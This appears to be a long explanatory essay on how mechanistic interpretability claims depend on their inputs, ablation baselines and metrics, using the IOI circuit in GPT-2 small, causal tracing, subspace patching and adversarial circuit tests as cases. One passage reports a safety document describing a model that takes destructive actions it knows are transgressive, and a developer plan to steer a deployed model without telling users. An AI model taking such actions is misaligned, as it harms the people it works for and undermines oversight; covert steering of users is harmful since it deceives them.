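# Stating the conditions under which an interpretability claim holds

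## Interpretability claims, the experiments behind them and the conditions they depend on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers change something inside a trained model and measure what happens to the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts this approach with behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

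Interpretability research usually produces mechanism claims, which state that particular internal parts of a model produce a particular behaviour in a particular way. Every mechanism claim rests on an experiment, for which researchers choose which texts to use, what to put in place of a removed part and which number to report. Many published findings changed when someone altered one of those choices. A validity condition is a circumstance (inputs, intervention, metric, model) under which researchers showed a claim to hold, or which the claim needs to hold. A validity record is the written list of these conditions, published with the claim.

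### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vectors. Later work on circuits builds on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In that description, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

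Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head reads from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and writes to the stream of the current one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information there. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, or 144 in all. The numbers a part produces during a run are its activations.

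After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, so the gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3.56 makes it about 35 times as likely. The logit difference is the logit for the correct next token minus the logit for a specified wrong one.

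### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with another value while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the output gets worse, the part mattered. The replacement value is called the ablation baseline, and the simplest choice is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) argues that zero is arbitrary and that later layers may depend on the average value a part normally supplies, so it uses the average over a set of reference texts instead. This removes only the information that varies across those texts.

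Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different input. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which describes a patching tool for non-experts, explain the method with two prompts and three runs:

- In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
- In the corrupted run the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
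- The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, with one activation from the clean run pasted in at a chosen layer and position.

If the prediction now moves towards "Paris", that one activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks into the answer. A full study repeats the patched run across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Activation patching can copy activations in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "denoising" for copying clean activations into a corrupted run and "noising" for copying corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the model needs the part to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If an answer requires two parts working together, restoring only one changes nothing, so denoising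 misses both, while noising either one breaks the answer. If each part can produce the answer alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising finds both.

Patching in either direction finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but misses any part that represents the fact that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

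In steering, a researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that is associated with some behaviour, and adds a multiple of it, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Barez and colleagues review one case in which a single direction pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. They caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, and that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

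### The indirect object identification circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small as the most studied one in any language model.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model reads a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". It should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", which appears once in the prompt, rather than the subject, "John", which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders, and filled them from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler was a single token, so each position had the same grammatical role in every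 copy of a template. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

According to Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads produce this result by a three-step procedure:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Suppress the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

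They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes only the connection between two chosen parts of the model. The heads fall into seven types.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
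| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to send the same duplication signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score of the right answer |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, then take over their job |

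The team was surprised to find backup heads when ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The reported size of the circuit also differs between versions of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper, still gives 28 heads.

### How the 87% score came about

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the 26 heads, by the following procedure:

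1. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no name is the right answer.
2. For each head and token position they averaged the activation over these three-name prompts, separately for each template. Miller and colleagues put the number of prompts at around seven per template.
3. They ran GPT-2 small on the IOI prompts and overwrote every head outside the circuit with its average. Heads inside the circuit kept their real activations only at the token positions that the circuit assigns to them. The MLPs ran untouched.
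4. They averaged the logit difference over all prompts, once for the circuit and once for the intact model, and compared the averages.

The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. On a prompt with these average differences, the full model makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit alone makes it about 22 times as likely.

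The 26 heads in the circuit carry out the task only when the rest of the model is still running. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, meaning that the model now favoured the wrong name. The heads also do not have to supply the information that a name comes next, because all the three-name prompts call for a name at the end and the averages preserve that information.

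Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The gap between them stayed small when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They reported this and concluded that their understanding was still incomplete.

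### The claim as a list of conditions

People tend to shorten the finding to "these heads do IOI". Six items turn that sentence back into something a reader can check.

| Item | As published |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | A higher logit for the indirect object than for the subject |
| Input distribution | 15 templates in two name orders, with single-token names |
| Intervention | Every other head set to its per-template average over three-name prompts; MLPs intact |
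| Metric | The circuit's average logit difference as a share of the model's |
| Tolerance | A 13% shortfall, accepted as "similar performance" without a cut-off |

Each added condition changes the claim. If the model isn't named, the claim seems to cover the whole GPT-2 family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which suggests that the mechanism in that model is more complicated.

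"Do IOI" is also vague about the behaviour. A reader could take it to mean that the model says "Mary", but GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, because that probability is calculated over the whole vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the same model on whether it got the expected name right and recorded 79.7%. Part of the gap from the original 99.3% may come from different prompts, but the original figure also measures something different, the model's choice between two names, which is the behaviour the 26 heads explain.

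Specifying the inputs limits the claim to sentences in which only one of the two names repeats. This limit matters even for the intact model. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small favoured "John" 23% of the time. Later studies tested the circuit itself on new prompts.

The intervention does more than set the difficulty of the test. Miller and colleagues argue that it helps define the task. With zero as the baseline, the information that a name comes next disappears along with everything else, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that work this out. With averages over three-name prompts, it can leave them out. Nor is the baseline the only choice to record. Miller and colleagues list five more:

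- the size of the parts
- whether the ablation hits whole outputs or single connections
- which token positions it covers
- whether it destroys the signal or restores it
- whether it targets the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies compared had made the same set of choices. Varying the choices for the IOI circuit moved its score well above and well below 87%.

Logit difference compares only the logits for "Mary" and "John", so a circuit could lose most of its tendency to predict any name and still score 100% if both logits fell by the same amount. A 13% shortfall may be acceptable to someone who wants to know which heads contribute most, but it is too large for someone who needs to rule out contributions from the rest of the model.

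With all six items included, the claim is roughly that in GPT-2 small, on prompts from 15 templates, 26 heads at stated positions keep 87% of the average logit difference between the two names when every other head's output is replaced with its average over three-name prompts and the MLPs run as normal. The faithfulness experiment supports this claim, not the much broader one that "these heads do IOI".

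### Why reuse raises the stakes

The missing items do most harm when someone builds on a claim without repeating its experiments. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that such findings are already used in steering, hallucination detection and AI auditing, although the people who depend on them have no standard way to verify them. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour, until a third showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable. Anthropic also uses such work in a June 2026 safety document, which cites "our interpretability analyses" as evidence that its Mythos 5 model is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the same document announced that Anthropic would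 steer a deployed model in a narrow set of cases without telling the user, a plan it replaced within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model. Regulators may also come to rely on interpretability findings. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must submit a safety report before they release a model, documenting the model's behaviour and their risk analysis (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If a developer supports that analysis with an interpretability finding, the regulator cannot judge the finding without knowing its inputs, baseline and metric.

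## Stating what kind of claim is being made

"These heads do IOI" could mean that the heads' activations correlate with the right answer, that changing the heads changes the answer, or that the model would have answered one particular prompt differently without them. Each reading needs different evidence, so a validity record should start by stating the kind of claim and the quantity the researchers measured.

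### Three rungs and an estimand

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that interpretability researchers state their claims in the language of causal inference, the study of how to infer cause and effect from data. They start from Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations |
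| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | An experiment plus an explicit account of what stays fixed |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, two variables can be correlated because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

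The rung gives the type of question. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, including the inputs and interventions it is averaged over. For a probe, it might be the accuracy with which a classifier reads "plural subject" from layer 8. For an ablation, it might be the average change in logit difference over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues also ask for the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations needed to measure the estimand.

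Their last item is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, an explanation of a model can only be as specific as the experiments behind it allow.

For the IOI circuit, the estimand is faithfulness on the templated prompts, and the intervention is ablating every head outside the circuit. The equivalence class contains any other set of heads that would score equally well, a problem discussed below.

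A claim can therefore be wrong even when its evidence comes from the correct rung, because the experimental results may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap. Closing it requires further assumptions, and the section on reporting standards describes an audit of how often papers omit them.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) further distinguish causal relevance from causal role within the intervention rung. In their example, silencing one song region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing at once, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect does not show what the region itself does. Ablating part of a language model has the same weakness, because later parts may fail or compensate.

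### Refusal on each rung

Joshi and colleagues work through the ladder with the example of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

On the association rung, researchers collect prompts, note whether the model refused each one, and test whether the activations *h* at some layer predict the outcome *y*, that is, whether p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

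On the intervention rung, researchers replace *h* with a chosen value *h̃*, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare the refusal rate with the usual one. Pearl writes the result as p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), where "do" marks a value the researcher set instead of observing. A difference supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

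The counterfactual rung concerns a single event. For example, if a model complied with a particular harmful prompt, we might ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of how the parts of the system depend on one another.

The line between the upper two rungs, intervention and counterfactual, is less clear for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice through identical weights, changing one activation in the second run. Joshi and colleagues still place activation patching on the intervention rung, because it establishes an average effect over prompts and a counterfactual also requires stating what stays fixed. They list when patching answers a counterfactual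 as an open problem. Until someone settles it, researchers can avoid the difficulty by recording whether a result holds on average or for each prompt.

### How often wording outruns evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how closely papers match their wording to their methods. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled each claim under human oversight, giving one rung for the method and one for the wording. The codebook placed "correlates with" on the first rung, "causally affects" on the second, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" on the third. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

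Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically because the authors described a patching result as a complete mechanism. It was two rungs for the other 23, as when authors train a probe and then write that the model "encodes" the concept. Gaps were as common in the body of a paper (52.9%) as in the abstract (53.3%), so the need to be brief does not explain them. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

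The headline figure depends heavily on the labeller. Seven language models labelled the same claims with the same codebook, and their gap rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, again one of the labellers, found a gap rate of 41.9% with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues decided in advance to count a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6 as substantial agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording. Shared training data may also have led them to make the same mistakes.

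Some of the coding rules also raise the count. The labellers treated "may encode" as "encodes". They treated "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although authors may use the phrase simply as a name. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their codebook puts it on the counterfactual rung, while their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association.

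The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a reader could take about half of these claims to mean more than the experiments established. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Two other cases show what can happen when people act on the stronger reading.

### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model holds facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure as follows:

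1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run with the original activations restored at one token position, across a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the amount by which the probability recovers.

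The effects, averaged over many facts, were largest in fairly early MLP layers. Meng and colleagues used this result to decide where to edit. Their editing method, ROME, alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the default is layer 6.

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether tracing effects indicate where to edit. If they do, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each at nine layers, and computed a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and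 adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may partly explain this result. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they edited the model to give the true answer on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

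Tracing and editing are both interventions, but they estimate different quantities, so comparing their rungs on the causal ladder would not have revealed the problem. Tracing measures how far restoring activations recovers the true answer when noise has been added to the subject. Editing measures how far changing weights raises the probability of a false answer when the prompt is intact. Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods answer different questions, and they do not reject tracing. Tracing helped show that activations at the subject's last token matter for recalling facts, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. The unsupported step was inferring which layer to edit from which activations carry the fact.

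### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

The second case is subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts it until the patch changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not store the concept along that direction.

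The geometry needs only two dimensions. Suppose that some part of a model has an activation made of two numbers:

- The first number differs between prompts, but no later layer reads it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- Later layers do read the second number, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. They call this direction dormant.

Prompt A produces (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0). The second number is 0 for both prompts, so the part of the model it represents does not contribute to any difference between the outputs.

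Now the researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal, the unit vector **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is

patched B = B + (**v**·A − **v**·B) **v**

A's projection onto the diagonal is 1/√2 and B's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying **v** by √2 gives (1, 1), and adding that to B gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it never takes in a normal run, and the later layers respond to it.

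| Copied from A into B | Result | Number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. It takes the difference between the prompts from the first number and passes it on through the second, a connection the model never makes by itself.

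Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. For each direction, they measured how much a patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that on average the model comes to prefer the wrong name.

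| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the three figures are similar. For the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole activation slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is poor evidence of anything the MLP has learned.

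They also connect this to the editing puzzle. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they closely reproduced ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit may therefore succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact, so a successful edit does not show where the fact was. This is not a defect in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model.

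### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion", though their measurements on the IOI task were much the same as those of Makelov et al. Patches along a trained direction produced the intended answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

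Wu and colleagues' main argument uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input *x*, its hidden layer holds (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the genuine carrier of the signal and the diagonal between the first two as illusory. But the output depends only on a weighted sum of the hidden values, so even the direction (0, 0, 1) has a component that doesn't affect it. Wu and colleagues remove that component and calculate that 20% of the effect remains. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

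The 20% depends on whether the direction is rescaled after the unreadable part is removed. Removing that part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. The patching rule assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the patch give 5 again, the full effect. In a footnote they predict that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. Their broader point still holds, because the test fails to single out the genuine direction under either calculation. Both directions keep their full effect with rescaling, and without it the illusory direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine one.

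The general lesson that Wu and colleagues draw is that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. A faithful description of a model may therefore include such directions. They also dispute the experiments:

- In the MLP, the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can fall by half while the answer stays the same, for example when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts share the signal, so one part that accounts for half of the shift still matters.
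- In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might work for no other fact.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one, and they accept that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would then need such a pair, and because random weights produce the same result. Their position also depends on the assumption that attention heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation.

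Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about what else would show that the model itself uses the direction. Later papers have not settled the question. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often create activations unlike any that the model produces naturally. They argue that this is harmless for some claims and misleading for others, particularly when the new activations switch on hidden pathways. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply.

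Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call an intervention spurious if it links two directions that the model treats as unrelated, rather than basing their argument on what later layers can read. They treat Makelov and colleagues' cases as a special case of this. Using a slightly more flexible form of DAS, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the language model Pythia-1b preferred a singular or a plural verb, a rule that English does not have. In a second experiment, they found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Ablating the two-dimensional subspace containing it only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its accuracy hardly depended on that subspace.

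*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests the simpler check of comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. When the direction has the larger effect, the paper shows that the excess comes largely from training objectives that reward a bigger effect, although the direction may look like a purer version of the concept. Even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. A record for a trained direction should therefore include both numbers and what the training rewarded.

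### Whether useful methods need this vocabulary

One objection is that none of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 version of this objection from Nanda and others, who propose that researchers judge interpretability by results on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. The editing case gives this view some support. Someone who wants to change a fact in GPT-J can try several layers and keep the best one, and according to Hase and colleagues' figures, tracing would add almost nothing to that choice.

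Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They point to model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. How much this objection matters depends on how the method is used. A team that can keep testing a method on the inputs it will meet may need no theory of why it works, but a team that must approve a safety measure before it is used on those inputs has to say what must stay the same for the measure to keep working.

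The objection is stronger against the terms than against the information they stand for. The sentence "Editing layer 6 of GPT-J gave an average rewrite score of 99% over 652 facts" states an estimand without using the word. A plain sentence like this is also more useful in a record than a rung number alone, given how often the labellers in the pilot study disagreed about wording. For causal tracing, the sentence could be "Restoring the MLP activations at these layers raises the probability of the true answer when the subject is noisy." Anyone planning to edit the model would see from it that they still had to test the edits.

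## Describing the inputs on which the claim was tested

The inputs are part of the estimand, so a validity record has to describe them well enough for someone else to produce more of the same kind. For a task built from templates, that means recording:

- every template in full, including the order of the names or other fillers
- the vocabulary that fills the templates
- the sampling rule, such as drawing each name at random with equal probability
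- the exclusions, and the reason for each
- the contrast inputs, which supply the replacement activations, and how they pair with the test prompts
- the worst results as well as the average
- any type of input on which the claimed algorithm should fail, and the result there

Small differences in wording can affect whether a claim holds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined 1,000 prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing a verb form that fits the subject. GPT-2 small used different circuits for different templates, and the templates fell into two clear groups. A study that drew its templates from one group would miss the circuits of the other. Vocabulary may also matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) investigates whether common and rare words lead to different circuits. Steering vectors also need testing on reworded prompts.

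Inputs are often excluded because of the method rather than the task. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names so that they could average activations position by position. They therefore did not test the circuit on names that GPT-2 small splits into several tokens. They averaged over contrast prompts with three different names because an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

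### Prompts that should defeat the claimed algorithm

If both names in a prompt occur twice, the three-step procedure for indirect object identification (IOI) would suppress both and have no name left to output. Wang and colleagues tested such prompts on the intact model by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the difference was 3.64, so the drop came from repeating the indirect object, not from the extra length.

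They did not run the circuit itself on these prompts, but Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated 200 prompts in the original format, 200 DoubleIO prompts and 200 TripleIO prompts. DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so that her name occurs three times. If the circuit suppressed whichever name occurs most often, it would answer "John" on the TripleIO prompts.

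| | Original format | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference in the circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model gets worse as "Mary" repeats, but the circuit hardly does. Based on the average differences on TripleIO prompts, "Mary" is about 3.4 times as likely as "John" in the model and about 24 times as likely in the circuit. A score of 2.586 therefore means that the circuit describes the model badly. A study that set only a minimum score would miss this mismatch, and the usual target is a minimum, given as "at least 80%" by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

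The two teams also got different figures for the intact model, 1.23 and 2.118, though each added one sentence about Mary. Anyone trying to find out why would need both full sets of templates.

### How the ablation gives the circuit the answer

The circuit outperforms the model because of the way researchers test it. Nainani and colleagues traced the effect through these steps:

1. In the original prompts, only the subject repeats. The circuit therefore includes a route from the second "John" through the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, but no such route from a second "Mary".
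2. In the intact model, a DoubleIO prompt sets off these heads at both repeated names. The S-inhibition heads receive one signal against "John" and another against "Mary".
3. When researchers score the circuit, the ablation overwrites the signal against "Mary" with an average, and only the signal against "John" gets through.
4. The name movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

The second "John" is the wrong answer in all three kinds of prompt. A circuit that can detect repetition only at that word therefore always moves towards the right answer, regardless of what the model would have done. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" because S2 is their label for the subject's second mention.

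The attention patterns fit this account. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the intact model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly. The original prompts could not have revealed any of this because they repeat only one name.

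Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find the circuits the model uses for them. They found the same 26 heads each time, but the connections rose from 110 to 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO, with each additional "Mary" adding ten connections to the duplicate token and previous token heads. With these connections, the circuits' logit differences fell to 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the model's, so the circuits did worse at the task but described the model better.

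The claim about the heads therefore covers more inputs than Wang and colleagues tested, but the original set of connections is adequate only for prompts in which one name repeats. How the model chooses between two repeated names remains partly unexplained. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John" in the prompt, and previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first. A single average over both name orders does not show this difference. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows how to record it by balancing the dataset across the two name orders and listing all 15 wordings.

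### Worst cases on ordinary prompts

Averages can also hide failures on the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with digits that make the second year later than the first.

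For each circuit, the researchers paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 contrast prompts, giving a million pairs. In each run, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the contrast prompt. They measured the result with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary and is 0 when the two are identical. In a second experiment, they drew a million pairs under the stricter matching rules of the original datasets. For IOI, these rules required both prompts in a pair to have the same place and object.

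| Circuit | Contrast prompts | Mean divergence | Worst divergence | Worst, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 14.64 | 5.57 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 8.83 | 15.47 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 12.07 | 5.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 9.97 | 9.19 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 5.31 | 3.09 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.60 | 8.47 |

The record should include the pairing rule, because the mean divergence for IOI falls from 5.15 to 0.59 when both prompts in a pair have the same place and object. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend unmatched pairs on the grounds that the claimed algorithm uses neither the place nor the object. But some of the resulting failures are less serious than they look. In the worst pair, Sean gives a basketball and the circuit's top output is "them" instead of "Tiffany". In the contrast prompt, Daniel gives a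 drink after Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden, and "them" is a natural way to finish that sentence. The activations substituted from the contrast prompt probably carried over that answer. Wang and colleagues' claim is also about which of two names gets the higher logit, so a circuit can output "them" without contradicting it.

The failures on matched pairs are harder to explain away. In all ten of the matched IOI pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list as the circuit's worst, the model's top answer is the right name and the circuit's is the repeated one, the opposite of what the circuit is supposed to predict. In one ordinary IOI prompt, Jacob gives a necklace at a house where he and Stephen have been having fun, and the model predicts "Stephen" while the circuit predicts "Jacob".

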